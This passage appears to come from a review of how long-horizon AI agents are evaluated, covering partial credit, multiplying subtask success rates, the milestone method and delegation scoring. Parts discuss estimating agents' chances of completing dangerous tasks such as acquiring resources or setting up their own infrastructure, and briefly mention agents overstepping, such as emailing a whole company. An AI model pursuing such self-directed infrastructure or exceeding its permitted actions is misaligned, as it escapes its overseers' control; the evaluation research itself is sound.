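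This looks very different from the timeouts in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, but that benchmark limits agents by time, while SkillHorizon limits their number of tool calls. SkillHorizon's instructions also let an agent stop with work unfinished as long as it says what remains, so an agent that stops early has failed to persist but hasn't necessarily made a false claim of success.

Meeting most local goals also became a weaker sign that a run would complete the whole task. Among runs that met at least 80% of their local goals, 92.1% completed the whole task in the smallest group and 65.7% in the largest. Among runs that met at least 90%, the figures were 95.3% and 71.6%.

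Part of this decline comes from using percentages, since the same percentage leaves more work unfinished in a larger task. The smallest document tasks have six to ten pages, so an agent that finishes 80% of the pages has at most two left. With 105 pages, it could have 21 left. In the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 85.8% of local goals but none of the tasks. Even the smallest of those tasks has 480 sets of records to process, so 14% is about 68 unfinished sets.

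### Why later steps reject correct results

An agent can also calculate correctly and still produce output that the next step can't use. In the social media tasks, agents can run ready-made scripts for some calculations. Liu and colleagues found that when a script ran successfully and the agent submitted the script's exact output, the next operation rejected 3.4% of submissions in the smallest group and 16.5% in the largest.

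Most of the rejected results either used the wrong earlier data or didn't fit the current load on an audience. A script only works with the inputs it receives, and the agent chooses them.

The finance tasks show how such an error spreads. One script converts a source's records into a standard format. The agent has to choose the right description of the source's format, table for matching customer identities and rule for conflicting records. The correct identity table may have appeared much earlier in the run. If the agent picks another table that looks valid, the script still runs without an error. A second script adds up the converted records, and the mistake may only appear when the agent tries to close that stage of the accounts.

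The regional totals in the sales report have the same problem. A correct result may also become unusable if its source changes after the agent has processed it.

Long runs make the right inputs harder to find. When a conversation gets too long for the model, SkillHorizon's harness replaces the older part with a summary. Steps that needed an earlier result passed their first check 84.5% of the time when the exact text of that result was still available, and 77.2% when it was not. After further attempts, the rates rose to 91.8% and 89.8%, but agents without the original text needed twice as many extra checks.

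The lost text may not be the only cause, because results that have dropped out of the conversation tend to be older and may belong to harder steps. Agents also got worse at correcting failures in general, fixing 87.9% of failed goals within seven further checks in the smallest group but 73.0% in the largest.

### Losing progress already made

Agents can also spoil their own finished work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, 65 runs ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these losses occurred in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position or overwrite a useful result. In 54 of the 65 runs, the agent was still working when time ran out and would have scored higher by stopping earlier.

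Losing progress was much less common than making it. Of 693 runs with a 30-minute grade, 267 gained more than 0.05 afterwards. The count of 65 runs that lost progress is probably too low, because the comparison misses runs that peaked after the first hour and then declined. The scores also can't show whether an agent made a mistake or drifted from its original goal.

Neither AgentBoard's progress rate, which never falls, nor a single grade at the end would reveal these losses. Repeated grading during the run does.

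### Not knowing which steps the task needs

Some agents can carry out every step but don't work out which steps are necessary. Shepard and Salimans found strong evidence of this while checking that their tasks were possible. They gave agents hints that named the app functions to call but not the values to enter. With these hints, even small models such as Claude Haiku completed around 80% to 100% of tasks, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% without them.

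On HealthAdminBench, step-by-step instructions similarly raised success above 90% for agents using the benchmark's own harness, according to Steel.dev. This shows that the agents can perform most of the individual actions, but it doesn't isolate planning as the cause of failure, because the instructions also reduce how much an agent has to search and remember.

Bedi and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.6's runs to see what went wrong. Many tasks require details from the patient record that the agent discovers it needs only when it reaches an insurer's form. The agents rarely went back to look them up, as a person would. They also forgot details they had seen, even though the harness gave them a place to keep notes.

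The third reported problem is that agents avoided downloading and uploading files. This may have more to do with the harness than with the model. Claude passed 49.3% of the subtasks that involved moving documents when it used screenshots in the benchmark's harness, and 92.3% when it used Anthropic's own tools.

Training on similar work also helped. Bedi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on runs from 100 tasks and tested it on the other 35. It passed 83.3% of subtasks, up from 65.4%, and completed 40.0% of tasks, up from 17.1%. The test was small, but the results suggest that the model had failed partly because it was unfamiliar with the procedures.

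The subtask scores in HealthAdminBench may also be somewhat inflated. All the results in the first table come from agents that received general guidance on using the websites. The published example of this guidance, which covers approval requests, labels the pages that count towards the score and tells the agent to visit them in order. This probably helps agents pass the checks on finding information more than it helps them with the decisions that follow.

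### Should partial progress count?

Li and colleagues argue that partial credit is necessary to compare agents on very difficult tasks. In their first test, ten of the 17 models had no perfect scores, so they tied on strict success. Four models each passed one task at the 0.95 threshold, but their mean scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32.

Shepard and Salimans take the opposite view and give no partial credit in *AutomationBench* because, they write, "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." A task also fails if the agent does something it shouldn't, such as emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching one person. They record how close agents come to finishing but leave this out of the score.

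A business might agree with them because of the costs in version 2.0. Between 83% and 99% of each model's total cost went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one.

But agents with similar strict scores can solve very different tasks. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led *AutomationBench* with 9.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6%. Results typically vary by up to one point between runs, so the two were effectively tied. Yet Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. An average partial score wouldn't show this difference either, so a developer choosing between them would need the results for each task.

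One way to test both positions is to compare how partial scores and completed tasks rank agents. Across 17 models, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation (Spearman's *ρ*) of 0.74 between mean score and pass rate, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

If partial credit only separated models with the same pass rate, its correlation with pass rate would be about 0.98. The actual correlation is 0.74, so partial credit also changes the order of models that weren't tied. But 0.74 is still high enough to suggest that partial progress is related to finishing.

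The correlation doesn't settle the dispute, though. Some of it is automatic, because a passed task also raises the mean score. Grok 4.5's 13 passes account for more than half of its mean of 0.51. But the pass rates are noisy, which would lower the correlation even if both measures reflected the same ability. Eleven of the 17 models passed two tasks or fewer, and one more pass could move a model from joint twelfth to joint seventh.

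The agent with the higher partial score can complete fewer tasks, and noise doesn't always explain the difference. In HealthAdminBench, GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's tools passed significantly more subtasks than Claude with Anthropic's tools, but Claude completed significantly more tasks. In SkillHorizon's largest group, GPT-5.6 Sol met 34.1% of local goals and completed four of 210 tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash met 21.3% of local goals and completed 17 tasks.

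## Can success on the whole task be predicted from success on its parts?

Multiplying an agent's success rates on the subtasks can badly underestimate or overestimate how often it will finish the whole task. On one benchmark with chains of 20 subtasks, agents finished 33 percentage points more often than this method predicts. On another with 18 subtasks, two of the three models finished 36 and 45 points less often than predicted, on average.

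### The independence baseline

The independence baseline, introduced in the previous section, is correct if errors on different subtasks are unrelated. For *n* subtasks with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

baseline = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) shows how this can fail with an example in which one coin toss decides two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so the baseline is 1/4. If both steps need heads, the agent completes both half the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, it never completes both. For any two subtasks, the true rate lies between

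the larger of 0 and (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1), and the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂

When both rates are 90%, the limits are 80% and 90%, so the baseline of 81% is off by at most 9 percentage points. When both are 50%, the limits are 0% and 50%. For longer tasks, the lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or 0% if that is negative.

In practice, subtask failures often share a cause. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides decisions about value-added tax into five subtasks, and notes that one wrong classification can also distort the choice of jurisdiction, tax rate and exemption. When one mistake causes several subtasks to fail in the same run, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs, so the agent finishes more tasks than the baseline predicts.

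The HealthAdminBench results in the previous section show the same pattern. Those tasks have 12.6 subtasks on average, which gives these rough baselines:

| Agent | Subtasks passed | Baseline | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, text list | 89.7% | 25% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots | 78.4% | 5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 82.8% | 9% | 26.7% |

All three agents completed at least twice as many tasks as the baseline predicts. The baseline also misranks the two screenshot agents, because it does not account for how failures are distributed across tasks.

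These subtask rates come from the same runs as the task results. Predicting a task result requires measuring the subtasks separately, which creates further problems.

### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to estimate how likely an agent was to complete dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. Agents almost never succeeded, so running the tasks from start to finish gave little information.

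Their milestone method divides the task into milestones, which are subtasks in a fixed order. For each milestone, the tester starts the agent in a prepared state, as if it had already finished the earlier ones, and measures how often it succeeds. The estimate for the whole task is the product

P(task) = P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ given *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ given *M*₁ to *M*ₙ₋₁)

This formula differs from the independence baseline by using each milestone's success rate given success on the earlier ones. It is exact however strongly the milestones depend on each other, as long as every successful run passes through all of them and the rates describe the states the agent actually reaches. For example, when both steps need heads, the second always succeeds if the first has, so the formula correctly gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

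The appeal of the method is its precision. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so its true success rate is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no success at all. With 100 trials of each milestone, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one success on both. The variances of the two estimates are

full runs: 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 0.0000249

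milestones: 2 × 0.05² × *v* + *v*² ≈ 0.0000026, where *v* = 0.05 × 0.95 / 100

The milestone estimate has a variance about 9.5 times lower than the estimate from full runs. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) prove that its variance is never higher when each milestone gets as many trials as there are full runs. They also point out that engineers use a similar technique, subset simulation, to estimate the chance of rare failures.

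The example somewhat favors milestone trials because it assumes that 100 full runs take the same resources as 200 milestone trials. If the tester stopped each full run at its first failed milestone, 95 of every 100 would end halfway. Using the saved resources for more full runs would reduce the advantage of milestone trials to a factor of about five, which is still large.

### Testing the milestone method

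Højmark and colleagues tested the method in 2024 as part of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They used ten short tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or following clues through a set of files. Each task had two to eight milestones. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, are long out of date, but the results still provide some evidence about the method.

They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times. Where possible, they started later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone instead of a human-written solution. They then graded the full runs in two ways.

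Under the strict grading, a run counted only if the agent submitted the correct value for every milestone in the right order. The estimates fitted well, and only one of the ten true rates fell outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside, and in all seven the agent had succeeded more often than the method predicted. Four of the tasks show the difference:

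| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a volume of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Follow clues through files | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The product estimates the chance of finishing by one particular route, so it leaves out runs that reach the right answer another way. Suppose a program has three bugs and an agent always fixes all of them, in a random order. If the milestones require one particular order, only one run in six follows it, so the estimate would be 17% for an agent that never fails. Højmark and colleagues give crosswords and large codebases as examples of work with many valid orders. In tasks as short as theirs, another route may only mean combining two calculations without submitting the value in between. The doubling task leaves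 little room for this, and its three figures nearly agree.

Underestimating success is a serious fault in a safety test, because it makes an agent's dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. Højmark and colleagues also chose tasks with a clear sequence, which should suit the method, so the bias could well be larger on open-ended work.

Under strict grading, the milestone estimate fit poorly on only one task, in which the agent had to edit a program twice. The estimate was 0.1%, compared with 1% in full runs. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the researchers suspected that these made the second milestone harder. The gap could also be due to chance, since the 1% is a single success in 100 runs, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would succeed at least once in about a tenth of such sets of runs. Starting the second milestone from a human-written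 solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, so the estimate can depend heavily on the starting state.

### Skipped subtasks in APIFlow-Bench

Multiplication can also give too low a prediction on much longer tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on work that uses APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. They built chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business systems and also ran each subtask alone. On the 20-subtask chains in nine of these systems, multiplying the separate success rates predicts that agents will finish 41.4% of the time, but they finished 74.4%.

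Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the grader checks only the final answer, the final state and the earlier results that later work depends on, so an agent need not complete every subtask in full. Second, a model that handles the early part of a system also tends to handle the rest.

The results support both explanations. The successful runs used a median of 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so many agents must have skipped or combined some of the work. Failures were also concentrated in two of the nine systems, where agents finished only 4% and 18% of the chains. The reported counts imply that agents finished about 92% in the other seven, roughly their success rate on single subtasks, so making the task longer had little effect there.

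The choice of nine systems probably exaggerates the gap between predicted and observed success. Wan and colleagues left out two others because no model could finish their long chains, and leaving them out raises the observed success rate. The gap remains when those two are included. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts about 35% success on a chain of 20, but it finished 72.7% of the chains across all eleven systems.

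### ArbiGraph: subtasks get harder inside a longer run

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *ArbiGraph*, designed tasks that leave almost no room for shortcuts. They join separate problems into a dependency graph, in which the agent has to solve the prerequisites to get the correct input for the next problem:

1. The agent requests the input for a problem and reports its answers to the prerequisites.
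2. If every report is correct, the tool returns the intended input.
3. If any report is wrong, the tool returns another valid input, chosen so that solving it correctly gives a different answer from the intended one.

Earlier answers work like passwords, so the answer to a geometry problem can unlock a programming problem without anyone having to convert one into the other. An early mistake leads to a wrong final answer unless the agent goes back and corrects the answer it reported. A limit of five requests per problem discourages guessing.

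The main tests used mathematics problems and problems that involve predicting what a piece of Python code will return. For each model, Golikov and colleagues selected types of problem it had solved on all eight trial inputs. They then ran the chosen problems alone another 30 to 50 times to measure the baseline success rates, because some of the perfect scores would have been due to luck.

Each full task had 18 problems, all needed for the final answer. The researchers arranged the same problems as a chain, as a "braid" of two branches that share a starting problem and meet at the final one, and as a "fan" that spreads out from one problem and converges on another. The table shows results for mathematics, except in the last column, which gives the average shortfall across both subjects and all three arrangements.

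| Model | Baseline | Chain | Braid | Fan | Average shortfall, both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 90.6% | 46.8% | 48.6% | 43.2% | 45.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.7% | 31.3% | 34.3% | 42.4% | 35.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 85.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 11.0 points |

Dependence between errors can't explain shortfalls this large. For Qwen's mathematics chains, the failure rates on the individual problems add up to about 0.3. If those rates had stayed the same when the problems were chained, Qwen would have finished at least 70% of the chains, however its failures were distributed. It finished 31.3%, so its success rate on the individual problems must have fallen. Golikov and colleagues calculate that a constant drop of only 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points per problem would account for Qwen's results on the chain and braid.

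They also traced each failed run to its first wrong answer. When the problems appeared in their normal order, between 78% and 100% of failures began at a problem for which the agent had received the intended input. Most failures therefore began with an error in solving a problem rather than a wrong report of an earlier answer. Qwen's success rate fell even on the first problem of the chain, which has no prerequisites, from 98.4% to 92.9% in mathematics and from 97.9% to 92.1% in Python. The prompt for a full task lists all 18 problems, so the extra text or the prospect of more work may have caused mistakes.

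The arrangement of the problems made no consistent difference, but their numbering did for some models. Shuffling the numbers in the braid, so that some prerequisites appeared after the problems that needed them, lowered Gemma's success rate by 16 points and GPT-OSS's by 7. With the numbers shuffled, 36% of Gemma's failures in mathematics began at a problem whose input it had never requested, compared with 7% in the normal order. Replacing half of the mathematics problems with other kinds lowered GPT-OSS's success rate by another 16 points after adjusting for difficulty, but had no clear effect on the other two models.

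Golikov and colleagues also tested whether agents skip unnecessary work. They disconnected one branch of the braid, which made eight problems irrelevant to the final answer, and checked how often an agent still solved seven of them correctly. GPT-OSS did so in 83% of runs, compared with 87% when the branch was necessary. Qwen's rate fell from 59% to 20%, and Gemma's from 75% to 18%. The baseline multiplies only the success rates of the problems that the final answer depends on, so it can correspond to a shorter run than the one the agent carries out.

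ArbiGraph is strong evidence that a longer run can make the same problem harder. The size of the effect may be different for other agents, since the three models tested are all open-weight and well behind the leading ones. ArbiGraph's problems are also unrelated, so an agent learns nothing from one that helps with the next. In APIFlow-Bench, by contrast, all the subtasks in a chain belong to the same system, so what an agent learns early may help it later.

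### Robot skills that work alone and fail in sequence

In ArbiGraph, a correct report always produces a clean input for the next problem, but a robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated home, where a language-model agent used trained skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up or opening a door, to carry out ten household tasks.

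When each skill was tested separately from snapshots of human demonstrations, with the robot already in a suitable position, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials (87%). When the agent used the same skills in sequence, it completed one task out of ten. Over 30 runs, it completed 19.5% of the planned steps on average.

The single completed task is weak evidence of a handoff problem, because the tasks need between four and 26 steps and an 87% success rate per step would lead to only about two completed tasks. The progress score is more informative, because the robot's average was less than half the roughly 45% that the earlier formula for a chain's expected score gives at 87% per step. The formula also assumes that the first failure ends the run, whereas the robot could try again.

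This comparison is rough, because the mix of skills differs between tasks and the two tests measured success differently. A vision-language model scored the separate skills, and people reviewed its decisions. One person scored the full runs from video and gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference. Even so, the shortfall is large enough to suggest that the skills worked less well when they started from the positions where earlier skills had left the robot.

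The robot often stopped where it could see an object but not reach it. Rui and colleagues changed the check on movement so that the object had to be within arm's reach. The robot then made 99 attempts at moving into position instead of 74, and completed one task, turning on a radio, where it had previously completed none. Better checks between skills would solve only part of the problem, because stopping too far away accounted for just 35 of the 130 failed attempts under the new check. In 37 others the robot couldn't find the right object, and in 58 it failed at the movement itself, for example by not closing its grip.

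### Why predictions can be too low or too high

Let *M* be the product of the measured success rates, *L* the true chance of finishing by the listed route, and *O* the chance of finishing any other way. Then

prediction − true success = (*M* − *L*) − *O*

When the subtasks are easier in the tester's prepared states than in a full run, *M* is larger than *L* and the prediction tends to be too high. When an agent can succeed by a route the tester didn't list, *O* is positive and the prediction tends to be too low.

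The 2024 test and ArbiGraph each mainly measure a different one of these errors, so their results are compatible. Højmark and colleagues mostly started their milestones from the agent's own work, which kept *M* close to *L*, and the remaining error came from other routes. In ArbiGraph, the checked reports make *O* almost zero, so the error comes from the difficulty of working inside a longer run.

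In an ordinary task, both errors can occur together and even cancel out. Suppose an agent passes each of two subtasks 90% of the time when the subtasks are tested separately, which predicts an 81% success rate on the whole task. In full runs it passes each only 80% of the time, so it completes the task by the listed route in 64% of runs. If it completes the task another way in a further 17% of runs, the prediction is exactly right even though both of its assumptions are false.

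*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging tasks, suggests that predictions based on the parts can be wrong in both directions. It tests separately whether an agent can plan the work and whether it can write the individual parts of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 completed five of the seven tasks for which it had passed both tests. It also completed three of the 22 for which it had failed both, because it noticed and corrected its mistakes. The separate tests are informative, but predicting success only when the agent had passed both would have missed 12 of the 17 tasks it completed.

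An agent can also succeed by correcting a mistake, which a list of milestones leaves out. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Agents therefore miss many chances to recover, but the sample can't show how often they recover overall because it includes only failed runs.

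*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that competence at subtasks doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task. ArbiGraph and the robot study support that conclusion. APIFlow-Bench also found that agents can complete the whole task more often than multiplying their subtask success rates would predict.

### When is it reasonable to multiply?

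To estimate the success rate of a whole task, a tester can multiply the rates for its parts if two conditions hold:

- Every successful run has to pass all the listed milestones in the listed order. Keeping a doubled number correct at every step comes close to this, and debugging a large program does not.
- Each rate has to describe how the agent performs after the earlier milestones in a full run, with the same files, history and remaining work.

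In the sales report example, a tester would need to check whether the agent draws the right conclusion from the totals it calculated earlier in the same session. Giving a fresh agent a clean table of totals would test an easier task.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the second condition can help. It joined two to four desktop tasks into chains and gave them to agents one at a time. GPT-5.5 completed 63% of the individual tasks in these chains. Multiplying that rate, given the mix of chain lengths, predicts that it would finish 25% to 28% of the chains. It finished 31%, a small difference that would be expected if some chains were easier than others.

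By then, the tester has already run the chains and no longer needs a prediction for them. Using the same rate to predict success on longer chains would be risky. In SkillHorizon, the share of subtasks that agents completed fell by almost half as the workload grew, and HORIZON found sharp drops in success as tasks became longer.

A safety test may only need an upper limit on the success rate. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out when multiplying the measured pass rates for each milestone gives a valid limit. The agent must have no other route to success and no way to skip a milestone. Its chance of passing each milestone must also never exceed the rate measured for it, whatever happened earlier in the run.

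An average success rate isn't enough for this last condition. Suppose that in 5% of runs an agent chooses an approach that solves both of a task's milestones, and in all other runs it fails both. Testing the milestones separately would give a 5% success rate for each, and multiplying those rates would give a predicted rate of 0.25% for the task. The true rate is 5%, 20 times higher, because every run that passes the first milestone also passes the second.

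An upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task also depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how much progress it loses when it fails. In a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues, two early Gemini models failed all ten trials at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent with such a record could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed.

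## How is an agent's own division of a task scored?

In the tests described so far, the benchmark's designers chose the subtasks. An agent can do well on such a test by completing those subtasks, even if it could not have divided the task on its own. Benchmarks that hide the division, such as PaperBench, still grade only what the agent produces, so a low score could come from a bad plan or from a good plan carried out badly.

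Other tests score the division itself by comparing it with a reference plan, having a judge assess whether it makes sense, or measuring whether it changes how often the agent finishes the whole task.

### WorFBench: comparing a plan with a reference

*Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduced WorFBench, a benchmark in which agents plan tasks but don't carry them out. The agent receives a task and usually a list of available actions. It writes an ordered list of subtasks, called the chain, and then adds links to turn the list into a dependency graph. The 2,146 test tasks include household chores, reasoning problems and jobs that combine several software functions.

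GPT-4 wrote the reference plans, mostly from known solutions. The researchers discarded about 15% of the data because a subtask did not match the right function, and about 30% because the graph did not reproduce the chain's order. People then checked the test set.

Scoring takes three steps:

1. A text-comparison model measures how similar in meaning each of the agent's subtasks is to each one in the reference. Two subtasks can match only if their similarity is at least 0.6, and each can have only one partner.
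2. For the chain score, *m* is the largest number of matched subtasks that the agent lists in an order the reference graph allows. The program tries up to 20 valid orders.
3. For the graph score, *m* is the size of the largest set of matched subtasks that have exactly the same links among themselves in both graphs.

If the agent's plan has *P* subtasks and the reference has *G*, both scores use the same formula:

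score = 2*m* / (*P* + *G*)

In one task, the agent must check whether admin@site.com and manager@site.com are disposable addresses and fetch their mail-server records. The reference has four subtasks: (1) check the first address, (2) check the second address, (3) fetch the first record, and (4) fetch the second record. It links 1 to 3 and 2 to 4.

Suppose an agent plans only three subtasks: check each address, then fetch the records for both in one step. That last step can match only one of the two lookups in the reference, say 3. The three matched subtasks are in a valid order, so the chain score is 6/7, or 0.86. But the agent's plan also links 2 to 3, and the reference does not. The largest set with identical links contains only two subtasks, such as 1 and 3, so the graph score is 4/7, or 0.57. (These figures leave out the start and end markers that WorFBench adds to each graph.)

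In the published results, which are now dated, GPT-4 averaged 67.3% on chains and 52.5% on graphs, and every model scored lower on graphs than on chains. Qiao and colleagues concluded that planning a graph is harder than planning a sequence. That is plausible, but the graph score is also stricter, because one extra link can lose the agent credit for a whole subtask.

GPT-4's own score is also hard to interpret. GPT-4 wrote the references while it could see the solutions, and its plans only partly matched those references when it could not. The partial match could mean either that GPT-4 planned worse without the solutions or that it found other plans that would have worked.

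### MS-Eval: deciding when to delegate

Many current agents divide work by delegating it to sub-agents, which work in separate contexts and return a summary to the main agent. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well agents do this on 166 office and research tasks in eight areas, including online teaching, company data and railway travel.

Each task has a reference plan that lists which sub-agents to use, what each should do, and which should work at the same time. For a task about surveying research papers, two sub-agents explore the sources, five then read one paper each, and two write the spreadsheet and the slides. The plans call for delegation in 89 tasks and no delegation in 77. Annotators based the plans on the task description, tools and required output. They aimed to run as much work as possible in parallel and to keep long searches out of the main agent's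 context.

Two rates measure whether the agent delegates at the right time:

- **Missed delegation** is the share of the 89 tasks in which the agent uses no sub-agent, apart from one that only plans.
- **Needless delegation** is the share of the 77 other tasks in which it uses at least one.

A third measure compares the delegated work with the reference. A language model labels each sub-agent by function, such as searching a company database or writing a spreadsheet, and sub-agents that do the same subtask at the same time count as one unit. A program then pairs the agent's units with the reference units. The match score uses WorFBench's formula, applied to unit counts summed over all tasks. The score does not cover the links between units.

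The combined index multiplies this match score by the average benefit of delegating:

index = match × (success + speed + cost) / 3

Each term in the brackets compares the same model with and without sub-agents. If *D* is the result with delegation and *S* is the single agent's result, the success term is *D*/(*D* + *S*). The speed and cost terms are *S*/(*D* + *S*), because lower results are better for both. A value of 0.5 means no difference. When sub-agents work at the same time, only the slowest one's steps count toward speed.

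A perfect match with no benefit or harm therefore gives an index of 0.5, not 1. Multiplying the two scores can also rank a less useful division higher. GLM-5.3 has the highest index of the eight models, about 0.25 (0.511 for match × 0.480 for benefit), even though its average benefit is slightly below the neutral 0.5. Kimi-K3 has an index of 0.18 (0.341 × 0.526), but it was the only model that did better than its single-agent version on success, speed and cost.

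### Which models gained from delegating?

The first four result columns report the measures above. The last column shows how the success rate on all 166 tasks changed when the model could use sub-agents with specialized roles.

| Model | Missed | Needless | Match | Index | Change in success, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | 17.9% | +10.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | 22.7% | +10.2 |
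| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | 24.6% | +4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 6.3% | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 20.8% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | 15.6% | −21.7 |

With sub-agents, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone and solved only nine that it had failed alone, a difference too large to be due to chance. Each task also cost about $4.20 more. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to mistakes that spread from one sub-agent to others. In one task, a sub-agent analysed some data in a few steps and returned a summary that left out important details. The task failed because the sub-agents writing the spreadsheet and emails relied on that summary.

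The smaller changes are less certain, because each model attempted each task only once with sub-agents and once without. With sub-agents, Claude Sonnet 5 failed 22 tasks it had solved alone and solved 15 it had failed alone. If each of those 37 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The paper concludes that closed models are generally better off working alone, but it tested only two.

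Some of the gains did not come from delegation. MiniMax-M3 solved 26 tasks that it had failed in single-agent mode, but used no sub-agents in 24 of them. Kimi-K3 used none in 13 of its 26 newly solved tasks. The different instructions may have helped, or the second attempt may simply have gone better. Qwen-3.8-Max provides better evidence for delegation, because the paper attributes 14 of its 20 newly solved tasks to sub-agents, which mostly helped by checking and repairing work or doing several parts at once.

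The harness also affects how much an agent delegates. With general-purpose sub-agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated in 9.0% of the tasks that did not call for delegation. With specialized sub-agents, that rate rose to 57.1%, while missed delegation fell from 52.8% to 16.8%.

### Can a good plan differ from the reference?

The main objection to reference plans is that most tasks have more than one good division. WorFBench allows for different orders of the same subtasks, but not for different subtasks or links. In the email example, both addresses belong to site.com, so a single lookup would find the mail server for both, yet the agent that planned one lookup lost credit. Fetching a record doesn't require knowing whether the address is disposable, so an agent could reasonably plan to do all four subtasks at once. That plan could get a perfect chain score but only 0.50 for its graph.

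The sales report shows that a working plan can even score lower than a broken one. The reference plan removes all the duplicate rows once, before any totals. One agent plans to remove them separately for each region, which would also give correct totals. Another forgets to remove them. Under WorFBench's formulas, the scores are:

| Plan | Subtasks | Correct totals? | Chain score | Graph score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
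| Remove duplicates region by region | 10 | yes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Never remove duplicates | 6 | no | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The first plan loses credit because only one of its four cleaning steps can match the single step in the reference. The second is missing just one subtask, and the formula does not reflect that everything after that subtask depends on it.

To test MS-Eval's reference plans more directly, Ding and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to follow them, which raised its match score to 92.5%. Its success rate was about the same as when it worked alone. It took about 13% fewer steps, counting only the slowest sub-agent when several worked together, but cost about 3.2 times as much. The plans may therefore save time, but there is little sign that they help this model complete more tasks.

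Across the eight models, the match score is also a poor guide to which ones gained. Its rank correlation with the change in success is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. In one research task, MiniMax-M3 did all the work itself and succeeded in 48 steps, though it had reached the 100-step limit in single-agent mode. The successful run counts as a missed delegation because the reference calls for several sub-agents.

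Sometimes the reference is right, though. In a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used five sub-agents to search for papers, as the reference advised, then added a sixth to write the document. The sixth took 70 steps, more than the 51 that the single agent needed for the whole task. A mismatch with the reference is a reason to inspect a plan, but it doesn't prove the plan is bad. The milestone test in the previous section had the same problem, because agents reached the right answer by routes the designers had not listed.

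### Judging a division without a reference

Judges can assess a division without comparing it with a fixed plan. *Recursive Agent Optimization* is a method for training an agent to launch copies of itself, which can launch further copies. In that paper, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) score each copy on the subtask it received, instead of giving it the score of the original task, known as the root task. The reward for an agent is

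reward = *s* + *λ* × (average *s* of its children)

where *s*, between 0 and 1, is its success on its own task, and *λ* sets how much it gains when the subtasks it delegated succeed. With *λ* at 0.4, an agent that fails its own task but whose children all succeed earns 0.4. One that succeeds while half its children fail earns 1.2. The researchers used this bonus only where agents delegated too little at first, and otherwise set *λ* to 0.

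For web research questions, one language-model judge grades the root task against a known answer. A separate judge grades each subtask, and its instructions require two things:

- The final answer must be correct.
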